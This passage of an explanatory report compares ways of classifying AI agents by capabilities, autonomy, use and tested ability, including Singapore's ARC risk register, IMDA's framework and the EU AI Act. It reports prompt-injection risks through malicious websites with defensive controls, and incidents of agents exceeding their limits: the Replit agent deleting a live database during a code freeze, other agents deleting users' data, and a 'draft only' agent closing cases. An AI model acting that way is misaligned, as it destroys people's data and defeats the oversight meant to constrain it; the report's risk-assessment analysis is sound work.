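The *Researcher* is a hypothetical agent that Khoo and colleagues compare to the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Perplexity. It clarifies the scope of a user's question, plans the research, searches the web and writes a structured report. Its three capabilities are planning, conversation, and internet and search access. Khoo and colleagues report that 38 risks apply to it. With a threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of these are relevant, and the developers have to adopt or adapt 17 controls.

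Their fully scored example is prompt injection through malicious websites:

- **Impact: 4.** Someone who manipulates the agent could cause harm beyond the system itself and damage the company's reputation.
- **Likelihood: 5.** Attackers have done this in real cases, and they need no access to the system.
- **Relevance.** Both scores reach the company's minimums, so the risk is relevant.

The paper recommends three controls for it. The first is a filter that looks for attacks in the text that reaches the model. The second is to "escape" web content before adding it to a prompt, which means neutralising any characters that might make it look like an instruction. The third is to use a search service that returns results in a fixed structure, instead of copying whole web pages. A new kind of attack might still get through all three.

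An impact of 4 seems a little high for an agent that can only search and write. Khoo and colleagues treat the Researcher as fairly low-stakes elsewhere because a person reads and verifies its reports. An attacker could corrupt a report but couldn't make the agent pay an invoice or delete a file. But the reader might not notice that a report had been slanted, and might act on it. An impact of 3 would also reach the threshold, so the outcome is the same.

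### The Agentic Fact Checker

GovTech Singapore's other worked example is a real system, the six-agent fact checker that its staff built. The assessors scored 35 risks, 17 baseline and 18 capability-specific. They used an older taxonomy, which had a separate entry for reasoning and combined tool use with delegation. By coincidence, the current register also gives 35 risks, but 18 are baseline and 17 are capability-specific.

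Only six risks had a product above 9:

| Risk | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|
| A model with poor safety training falls for prompt injection | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Tools that don't check their inputs let prompt injection through | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| The system makes up facts | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Malicious websites carry out prompt injection | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| The system returns unreliable information or websites | 5 × 4 = 20 |
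| Malicious files or data carry out prompt injection | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The next highest product was 6, so a minimum of 3 on each scale would have kept the same six risks. Four of them are forms of prompt injection, so the team had about three problems to solve. The count of six partly reflects how finely the register divides prompt injection, which is a reason not to treat the number of relevant risks as a measure of danger.

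The risk of unreliable information shows the full procedure:

- **Impact: 5.** If the system accepts poor sources as authoritative, it fails at its main purpose and could spread false claims.
- **Likelihood: 4.** The assessors regard this as a core risk for any fact checker.
- **Controls.** The system should favour government sites, universities and well-known publishers, and check some claims against more than one source.
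- **Residual risk.** The system may still struggle to recognise good sources on specialised subjects. The team planned to start with small pilots in particular fields and have experts check the answers.

The impact score doesn't fit the scale in GovTech Singapore's guide for governance teams, where 5 means a loss above $1 million, irreversible harm or something similarly serious. A poor source in an internal tool would rarely cause that. The assessors seem to have scored how badly the failure would damage the system's purpose, not how much harm it would cause. An impact of 3 would give a product of 12 and still keep the risk on the list, but an impact of 2 would give 8 and remove it. Two teams that interpret "impact" differently could therefore list different risks for the same system.

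The example also shows why the last step should look beyond the risks that passed the threshold. The assessors scored the risk of an early mistake spreading through the chain of agents at 3 × 2, which did not pass the threshold, so they dropped it. But when they reviewed residual risks, they named a very similar danger as one of their three main concerns: "cascading hallucination", in which false information from an early step passes through the later ones.

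### The Vibe Coder and the Replit deletion

The *Vibe Coder* is Khoo and colleagues' hypothetical coding assistant for people who can't program. A user describes a simple web app, and the assistant writes the code, runs it and shows a preview. If the user is happy, the assistant puts the app in a *staging environment*, a place for testing software before the public can use it. The assistant has seven capabilities: planning, tool use, conversation, internet and search access, code execution, file and data management, and system management. Khoo and colleagues report that 48 risks apply to it, and that 25 of these count as relevant when the minimum score is 3 on each scale.

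One of the 25 is that the assistant overwrites or deletes files or database tables. The source is file and data management, the failure mode is either a mistake by the agent or manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard is harm to data and applications. The scores are:

- **Impact: 3.** The app never leaves the staging environment, but a deletion would still do serious damage to the system.
- **Likelihood: 4.** Replit's assistant has failed in this way, though such failures are fairly rare and hard to reproduce.
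- **Relevance.** Both scores reach the minimum of 3.

In the Replit case of July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. Khoo and colleagues cite a Fortune report whose headline describes the tool wiping a software company's database and apologizing for a "catastrophic failure". The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to delete data. Making the database read-only during the freeze would have protected it much better.

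An impact of 3 is reasonable for the deletion in the Vibe Coder's staging environment because no customers depend on the data. If the same deletion destroyed a live customer database, the company could easily lose more than $100,000, which would raise the impact to 4, or to 5 if it had no backup and lost more than $1 million.

The likelihood score is less certain. GovTech Singapore's definition of 4 combines "likely to occur" with "observed in comparable systems". The Replit case meets the second condition, but Khoo and colleagues themselves call such failures fairly rare, which suggests a 2. With a 2, the risk would fall below the threshold, and a tool that routinely writes to databases would need no protection against deleting them. A 3 or 4 is probably right, because agents from Google and the OpenClaw project have reportedly also deleted users' data. But organisations should decide in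 advance whether a known incident is enough for a 4.

The most useful of the register's controls here would be keeping old versions of data so that someone can restore them, withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it, and requiring a person's approval for destructive changes. The first is cardinal and the other two are standard. A coding assistant needs write access to its own app's database, so protection in the Vibe Coder's case would have to come mostly from the approval requirement and the old versions.

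Another of the register's cardinal controls, which requires a review of all agent-generated code before it runs, fits this product badly. The Vibe Coder's users can't do the review because they can't read code, and having an engineer do it for them would defeat much of the product's purpose. The company could instead scan the code automatically and apply another cardinal control, running the code in an isolated environment with no network access by default. Under "comply or explain", it would have to explain why that was enough.

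### Totals that don't match the register

The totals for the Researcher and the Vibe Coder can't have come from the register printed in the same paper. The Vibe Coder supposedly has 48 applicable risks, but the whole register contains only 46, and nine of those belong to capabilities that the Vibe Coder lacks. The correct sums are:

- **Researcher:** 18 baseline risks, plus 2 for planning, 6 for conversation and 2 for web search, make 28, not 38.
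- **Vibe Coder:** 18 baseline risks, plus 2 for planning, 1 for tool use, 6 for conversation, 2 for web search, 2 for code execution, 4 for files and data, and 2 for system management, make 37, not 48.

The most likely explanation is that the totals come from an earlier, longer register. Khoo and colleagues say that the Vibe Coder has twice as many capability-specific risks as the Researcher. If its 10 extra risks account for that doubling, the Researcher had 10 and the Vibe Coder 20, which leaves 28 baseline risks in each total. The printed register has almost the same number of capability-specific risks, 10 and 19, but only 18 baseline risks. Ten baseline risks missing from the printed register would therefore explain nearly all of the difference between it and the totals.

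The list of the Researcher's ten relevant risks has the same problem. It includes numbers 53 and 54, but the printed register stops at 46. Three more belong to tool use, computer use and other programmatic interfaces, which the Researcher doesn't have. A sixth, slow detection of failures, scores only 2 and 2 in the paper's own detailed assessment, well below the threshold. So at most four of the ten can be right.

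That detailed assessment, in the last appendix, marks nine risks as relevant, including prompt injection through websites, unreliable information, made-up facts, and errors that spread between agents. At least five of the nine are missing from the list in the main text. The appendix also gives two different impact scores, 1 and 2, for the inability to audit failures, and no score for runaway feedback loops between agents. The figure of 17 controls doesn't match the printed table either, which has 18 controls in total for the eight listed risks that do exist.

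Khoo and colleagues kept the totals and risk numbers unchanged in the version for the 2026 conference proceedings. They left out the appendices and directed readers to the online register, which also has 46 risks.

A more practical problem is that the printed register seems to put several controls under the wrong risk, usually one entry too early:

| Control | Where the printed register puts it | Where it seems to belong |
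|---|---|---|
| Reduce the rate of made-up facts | Disclosure of personal information | Made-up facts |
| Escape web content before adding it to prompts | Leaked payment credentials | Prompt injection through websites |
| Require a person's approval for destructive changes to data | Vulnerable or malicious code | Deletion of files or data |

The other worked examples support these corrections. The fact checker's assessors used the first control against made-up facts, and the paper's main text recommends the second against malicious websites. The same slip appears in GovTech Singapore's online guide, which leaves escaping out of the controls for malicious websites.

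The third misplacement could do real damage. A developer whose agent can edit files but can't run code would look up the deletion risk and find advice about keeping old versions and limiting the rate of database operations. They could miss the advice to ask a person before deleting anything, because it is listed under running code. The Vibe Coder's developers would probably still find it, since their system also runs code.

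None of this undermines the procedure, but an organisation that adopts the register should check every control against its risk before developers rely on it. A central register is meant for everyone to reuse, so any mistake in it will spread to every project that uses it.

### The four profiles compared

| | Plain chatbot | Researcher | Agentic Fact Checker | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Conversation | Planning, conversation, web search | Planning, delegation, tool use, conversation, web search, files and data | Planning, tool use, conversation, web search, code execution, files and data, system management |
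| Applicable risks, as published | None published | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| Applicable risks, from the printed register | 24 | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Relevance threshold | Depends on the company | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Product above 9 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
| Relevant risks | Depends on the threshold | 10 in the text, 9 in the appendix | 6 | 25 |
| Scored example (impact, likelihood) | Made-up facts (2, 5) | Prompt injection through websites (4, 5) | Unreliable information (5, 4) | Deletion of data (3, 4) |

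The corrected totals are surprisingly close. A coding assistant that runs programs and changes system settings has 37 applicable risks, and a chat window with no tools has 24. Much of this similarity comes from the 18 baseline risks, which are included in every system's total even though many of them mean little for the simplest systems. The fact checker has nearly as many applicable risks as the Vibe Coder, though it can't change any of the data it reads.

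The systems differ much more after scoring, with 6 relevant risks for the fact checker and 25 for the Vibe Coder. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each example uses a different threshold. Khoo and colleagues attribute the Vibe Coder's high number partly to its lower threshold. The threshold may matter less than they suggest, since lowering the Researcher's to match wouldn't make any more of its capability-specific risks count as relevant. They haven't published the Vibe Coder's other scores, so readers can't check how many of its 25 risks would drop out under the higher threshold.

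Most of the sorting therefore happens when someone scores the risks, and the scores depend heavily on facts that aren't in the capability profile. The Vibe Coder's deletion risk gets a 3 because the app stays in staging, and the Researcher gets low scores for several risks because a person checks its reports. If a company moved the coding assistant to a live database, or stopped checking the Researcher's reports, that system would be much more dangerous with the same list of capabilities, and the company would need to score its risks again.

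## Sorting systems by their autonomy or by their use

Two systems with identical capability profiles can carry very different risks, because a profile leaves out how closely people supervise a system and what they use it for. Some critics would therefore sort systems by autonomy, since an agent that acts unchecked can do more damage than one that has to ask first. Others, including the EU's legislators, would sort them by use, since a mistake matters more in hiring than in holiday planning.

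### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
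| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear an obstacle or approve a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its tested ability and its tools. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and capability profile stay the same at every level. Its user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, changes it when the user objects, and checks its references with the user. At level 5, it finds the literature, analyses the data and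 delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how much risk each level adds. Feng and colleagues don't assume that more human involvement is always safer. A bored approver may agree to everything, and a user who doesn't understand a very complex task may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

A more serious problem is that the proposed test for autonomy measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much supervision it gets. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it fails, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. A weak agent that a developer releases to work unsupervised would fail the early rounds and receive a low level, even though such an agent needs watching.

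Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers specific tools and a specific environment, and changing either can invalidate it. Even a scheme based on autonomy therefore needs an up-to-date record of what the agent can do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is unrelated to GovTech Singapore's ARC, adopts all five levels of the scale. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs them with a separate five-level scale for agency. Autonomy may also help courts decide who should pay for an accident. A policy brief from the think tank interface cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy.

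### Four dimensions and four profiles

A single scale can't separate an unsupervised chess program from an unsupervised car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. They adapted their autonomy scale from the one used for self-driving cars. The levels for three of the dimensions are roughly as follows:

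| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any field |
| 1 | Does one task alone, and the rest under direct oversight | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence | Masters a group of closely related tasks |
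| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Works across fields that need different mental skills |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Works across most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

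*Efficacy* is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and on where it operates:

| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated (through people) | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The four ratings together make up an *agentic profile*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four examples:

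| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can do nothing worse than lose a game. Waymo's car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but far more able to hurt someone. Each dimension also calls for a different response. Systems with higher autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with higher efficacy need stronger safety measures. More complex goals make an agent's work harder to check, and greater generality makes rules for a single industry less adequate.

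The efficacy table has no column that fits many of today's agents. In a "mediated" environment, an agent affects the outside world only through people, and in a "physical" one it handles tangible objects. An agent that pays an invoice or deletes a customer database does neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude as working mainly in a mediated environment, but note that it can also act more directly through other software. Adding a column for live digital systems would solve the problem.

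The ratings also depend on judgement. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it can't change the rules of Go, but its complete mastery of the game could support a "comprehensive" rating, which would give it a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing good measures is a large task. For goal complexity, they suggest comparing the length of the tasks that an agent completes with that of the tasks people complete, which would add tested ability to the profile.

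### Tracking changes in who decides

Ratings can also go out of date without any change to the software. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes medical software that a hospital introduces to advise clinicians. If the clinicians come to trust it so much that they rarely overrule it, the software is in effect making the decisions, even if its official role is still to advise.

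Engin and Hand propose *dimensional governance*, which means tracking each system along three dimensions:

- **Decision authority:** who makes the final decision?
- **Process autonomy:** how far does the system run without human intervention?
- **Accountability:** who is responsible for the outcome?

Oversight changes when a system crosses a threshold. For example, people may have to check samples of the output instead of all of it, or a system may go from making recommendations to making decisions. Engin and Hand compare these thresholds to the cut-off in credit scoring. Lenders rate borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off as the economy changes.

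Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but object that it depends on accurate measurements and well-chosen thresholds, which are hard to achieve. Engin and Hand reply that governments already rely on constructed measures such as GDP and inflation. They suggest measuring autonomy partly by the share of decisions a system makes without approval, though they admit validated measures will take a lot of research.

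The objection is strongest for accountability, which is hard to reduce to a number. It is weaker for decision authority, because a hospital can count how often clinicians overrule the software. That count still needs interpretation, since clinicians also have little reason to overrule software that is usually right. The ARC Framework has a similar weakness, because its scores and thresholds rest on judgement, but it has the practical advantage of producing a list of specific controls. Khoo and colleagues state in their own comparison that neither approach has been evaluated empirically.

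### Singapore's two axes

IMDA avoids choosing between capabilities and autonomy. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, treats action-space and autonomy as separate properties that a developer can set independently. It illustrates them with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults, but can't change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features independently |
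| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read one, and can't change files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |

An organisation can therefore make an agent safer either by removing its write access or by keeping the access and requiring approval. IMDA adapted its levels of human involvement from Feng and colleagues, but it also considers an agent's instructions when assessing autonomy. An agent that has to follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgement, even if nobody approves the individual steps.

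In IMDA's list of risk factors, the use case and the scope of an agent's actions affect the *impact* of a failure, while autonomy affects its *likelihood*. This is a useful starting point, but autonomy can also affect impact. An unsupervised agent might repeat a mistake a thousand times before anyone notices, and IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to prevent harm. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that Singapore, unlike the EU, doesn't put systems into risk tiers.

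One of IMDA's case studies shows that a single agent can have several levels of autonomy. Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers every action in this tier reversible. That seems doubtful for access requests, because someone could read a confidential file before the company withdraws their access.

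In practice, a system's autonomy and its capabilities often change together. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy for scheduling a meeting. At the lowest, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the third, the software schedules the meeting itself and tells the user afterwards. It has become more autonomous, but it has also gained the ability to send invitations.

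The guide also gives an example of a label failing. A public service uses an agent that is supposed only to draft replies, but the agent starts closing people's cases because some actions in the ticketing system close them automatically. A "draft only" label is reliable only if the agent's permissions enforce it.

### Running agents below their limits

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn the distinction between ability and permission into a procedure. They give each system two levels, one for what it could technically do and one for what the company allows. They call the first level "capability", but they mean skills such as reasoning, planning and using tools.

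| Level | What the system could do (C1 to C5) | What the company allows (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Make recommendations, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action, or another safeguard |
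| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies set in advance |

Reviewers assess the technical level first, which sets an upper limit on the permitted level. They then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

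One of the two deployments the paper describes is a group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically work at level 4, because it can turn a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into a series of steps. The company runs it at level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data or waste computing resources. Level 3 is acceptable because staff can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs.

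The other deployment helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It can search databases, interpret equipment drawings and calculate the equipment size a well needs. It could technically work at level 3, but the company restricts it to level 2, where it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a company can't easily undo a wrong choice once the equipment is in a well.

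These are real systems, so they show that the procedure is usable. But Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or incidents, and they don't compare either system with a version that had more or less freedom. The examples therefore can't show how much the lower levels improved safety.

They help show where an autonomy scale adds information. Moving the data agents from level 3 to level 2 would stop them from launching repair jobs, which would also change their capability profile. Moving them from level 3 to level 4 would be more dangerous, but a capability profile would not show the change, because the agents could take the same actions as before, only without approvals.

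### Sorting by use: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly assigns duties according to what a system is for. It has four broad classes:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans certain practices outright. From 2 December 2026 these include systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator.
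- **High risk.** This class covers sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and vehicles. Providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- **Limited risk.** Providers have to be open about certain things, such as the fact that a user is talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Most other systems have few or no specific duties under the Act.

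The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

The best argument for sorting systems by use is that very different systems can do the same harm. An applicant who is unfairly rejected loses the same job whether the ranking came from a sophisticated agent or a simple scoring program. The employer chooses the program but is little harmed by a wrong rejection, so it may underestimate the risk. A legal duty attached to recruitment protects the applicant regardless of how the employer scores its own system. Uses also change more slowly than technology, and employers will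 still be choosing between applicants when today's tools are obsolete.

Engin and Hand give a similar reason. The same model poses little risk when it helps with creative writing and needs strict oversight when it supports clinical diagnosis. Specialists are also better placed to write the rules for their own field. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that self-driving cars need rules about road safety, while classroom assistants need rules that protect children.

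But a general-purpose assistant has no single use, and its users may find uses that the provider never planned. A system's influence can also exceed its official purpose. The Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields if they do only narrow or preparatory work and don't profile people. Yet Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring tools that were introduced to support decisions but gained real authority as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

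Sorting by use also misses dangers that have little to do with the field in which a system is used. An agent that pays invoices can empty a company's account, and one with access to a database can delete the data, but neither activity is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. A company that relied on the Act alone could give the least attention to the agents that can do the most damage.

### One coding assistant in three jobs

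The Vibe Coder, Khoo and colleagues' hypothetical coding assistant, shows how much the schemes disagree. Suppose a company uses it in three ways without changing its tools or permissions:

- **Prototypes.** It builds apps in a staging environment, and a user approves each preview.
- **Live site.** It changes a live website and customer database without asking anyone.
- **Recruitment.** It runs job applicants' coding tests overnight and ranks the applicants. A recruiter decides whom to interview.

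Applying each scheme's definitions gives roughly these results:

| Scheme | Prototypes | Live site | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC capabilities | Seven | The same seven | The same seven |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Close to level 5, observer | Close to level 5 while it ranks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | 2 | 3 or 4, as no column fits | 2 or 3 |
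| Engin and Hand | User decides | System decides and acts | System works alone, but recruiter decides |
| IMDA | Larger action-space, less autonomy | Larger action-space, more autonomy | Larger action-space, more autonomy while it ranks |
| Zheng and colleagues | C4, run at A3 | C4, run at A4 | C4, run at A2 |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The ARC list doesn't distinguish between the jobs. The EU AI Act singles out recruitment but treats the prototypes and the live site alike, though only work on the live site can destroy customers' data. Zheng and colleagues' scheme does nearly the reverse, giving recruitment the lowest permitted level because the assistant only advises, even though a biased ranking could cost many people a fair chance at a job.

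The autonomy schemes also rate the recruitment assistant differently. Feng and colleagues' scale rates it high because it asks the user nothing while it works. Zheng and colleagues' scheme rates it low because a person takes the final action. Engin and Hand's approach describes it best because it separates how independently a system works from who makes the decision. An assessor using their approach would also notice if a busy recruiter started interviewing the top five names without looking at the rest, which is the most likely problem.

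### Can risk scores supply the missing context?

Supporters of capability taxonomies can reasonably reply that context enters later, through the impact and likelihood scores. Khoo and colleagues tell developers to consider the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. They say a made-up fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work, and single out hiring as a sensitive use.

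This reply works well for the live site, where deleted data would get a higher impact score than in staging. Autonomy also affects the assessment, because human approval is one of ARC's controls and removing it raises the residual risk. The full ARC assessment would therefore separate the prototypes from the live site.

The reply is less convincing for recruitment, because developers can only score risks that they have thought of. ARC includes biased decisions among its hazards, but none of the register's baseline risks or conversation risks specifically covers an unfair ranking of people. The closest entries concern offensive content and a model that doesn't follow its organisation's aims. A careful assessor could interpret one of these broadly enough to cover unfair ranking, but a hurried one would probably score the entries as written and miss the main danger. An organisation could fix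 this by adding a short list of risks for each sensitive use and including it in every assessment of that use.

Another weakness is that scores can go out of date. Adding a tool changes the capability profile, which gives the central team an obvious reason to review the system. But the profile stays the same when the system is put to a new use or loses an approval step, so the old scores can stay in place for months. Developers could also record on the ARC form what the system is for and which actions need a person's approval. If a change to either required new scores, moving the coding assistant to the live database would trigger a review before it accessed any customer's record.

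## Sorting systems by how well they perform on tests of ability

A form that records a system's tools, its purpose and who approves its actions does not show how good the model is. Two research agents with the same tools and the same job get the same entries in ARC's cognitive category, even if one plans expertly and the other carelessly. The careless agent is the bigger worry in ordinary office work because it makes more mistakes, but the expert agent is the bigger worry when it comes to the worst harms. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, so a model with that knowledge is dangerous even if it can only answer questions.

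ARC's risk register has no category that fits well with the danger of a system giving accurate advice about weapons. The closest of its six conversation risks is unqualified advice in fields such as medicine, which is a concern because the advice may be wrong.

Some researchers, developers and governments sort AI systems by their tested ability, which most of them call "capability". Some of them compare AI with people across a broad range of abilities. Others set thresholds for a few dangerous abilities and attach safeguards to those thresholds.

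### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators are nine scales, each covering one area of human ability: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the published set.

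Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with a search engine, and at level 5, AI matches every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs reliably. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

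Ideally, every rating would come from a test that both people and AI had taken, but many abilities have no such test. Researchers have decades of benchmarks for language and vision but no formal tests for much of social interaction and creativity, so the OECD relied on experts' judgement for those abilities. The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with an average person or an expert, so the same level on two scales can mean different things.

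As of November 2024, the OECD rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had reached level 3 for language. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* explains that the model missed a higher rating because it made things up and had little ability to keep learning. The OECD planned its first update to these now outdated ratings for the start of 2026. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presents a new measure based on the scales but no new ratings.

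Even up-to-date ratings wouldn't help a company compare its own systems, because they describe the best that AI in general can do. The company would have to rate each system using the descriptions of the levels.

### From abilities to jobs

The OECD's new "AI Capability Gap index" (2026) compares AI's abilities with those a job requires. If a job needs level 4 in social interaction and AI has reached level 2, AI is two levels short on that scale. The index combines the shortfalls on all nine scales. A low score means that AI is close to having the abilities the job needs, so the job is more exposed.

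Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports results for about 900 occupations. These are some of the scores for broad groups:

| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal; education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

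The index depends heavily on its underlying ratings. If AI gained one level in the cognitive abilities, many jobs in computing, business and finance would also become exposed. The OECD stresses that exposure does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

A high score doesn't make a job safe from AI's mistakes, because an employer can use AI for work it does badly. A council that gives an AI system a social worker's cases takes a much bigger risk than a company that gives one a billing clerk's work, which AI can probably do, even though social work ranks as less exposed in the index.

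### Comparing AI with people's mental abilities

Two groups of researchers have built taxonomies to track progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based theirs on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of research on test results. They divide intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10%, and give 100% to an AI that matches a well-educated adult in all of them. Their scores for two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025, were:

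| Area (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

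Developers have since released much stronger models, but the table still shows why a total score is a poor guide to risk. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A company that expects an agent to remember a safety instruction for weeks should care far more about the memory score. According to Summer Yue, the OpenClaw agent deleted her email after losing an instruction, a failure that better mathematics would not have prevented.

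At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten "cognitive faculties" and no total. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An evaluator would build a system's profile in three steps:

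1. Test the system on private tasks for each faculty, so that it can't have seen the answers during training.
2. Give the same tasks and tools to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. Work out what share of those people the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues haven't yet scored a real system. They find large gaps in the existing tests, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

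Risk teams prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because results for the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. But a tool can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. This matters less to a risk team than to a scientist studying intelligence, but the team does have to repeat the test when the tools change.

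Ability scores don't always correspond to the items on a list of enabled actions, even when the labels match. "Tool use" appears in both ARC and Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy. In ARC it means deciding which tool a step needs. Burnell and colleagues put it under generation, which covers how well a system carries out an action, while choosing the action falls under other faculties. An agent could therefore score well on their version and still keep choosing the wrong tool.

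Both taxonomies also leave out a system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks. Burnell and colleagues say evaluators need to measure these separately. An agent could outperform nearly everyone on all ten faculties and still be unsafe to trust with an email account if it tended to skip approvals.

### Predicting success one question at a time

A company usually wants to know whether a model will succeed at a particular task, which a broad score can't tell it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, address this by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales. Their method works as follows:

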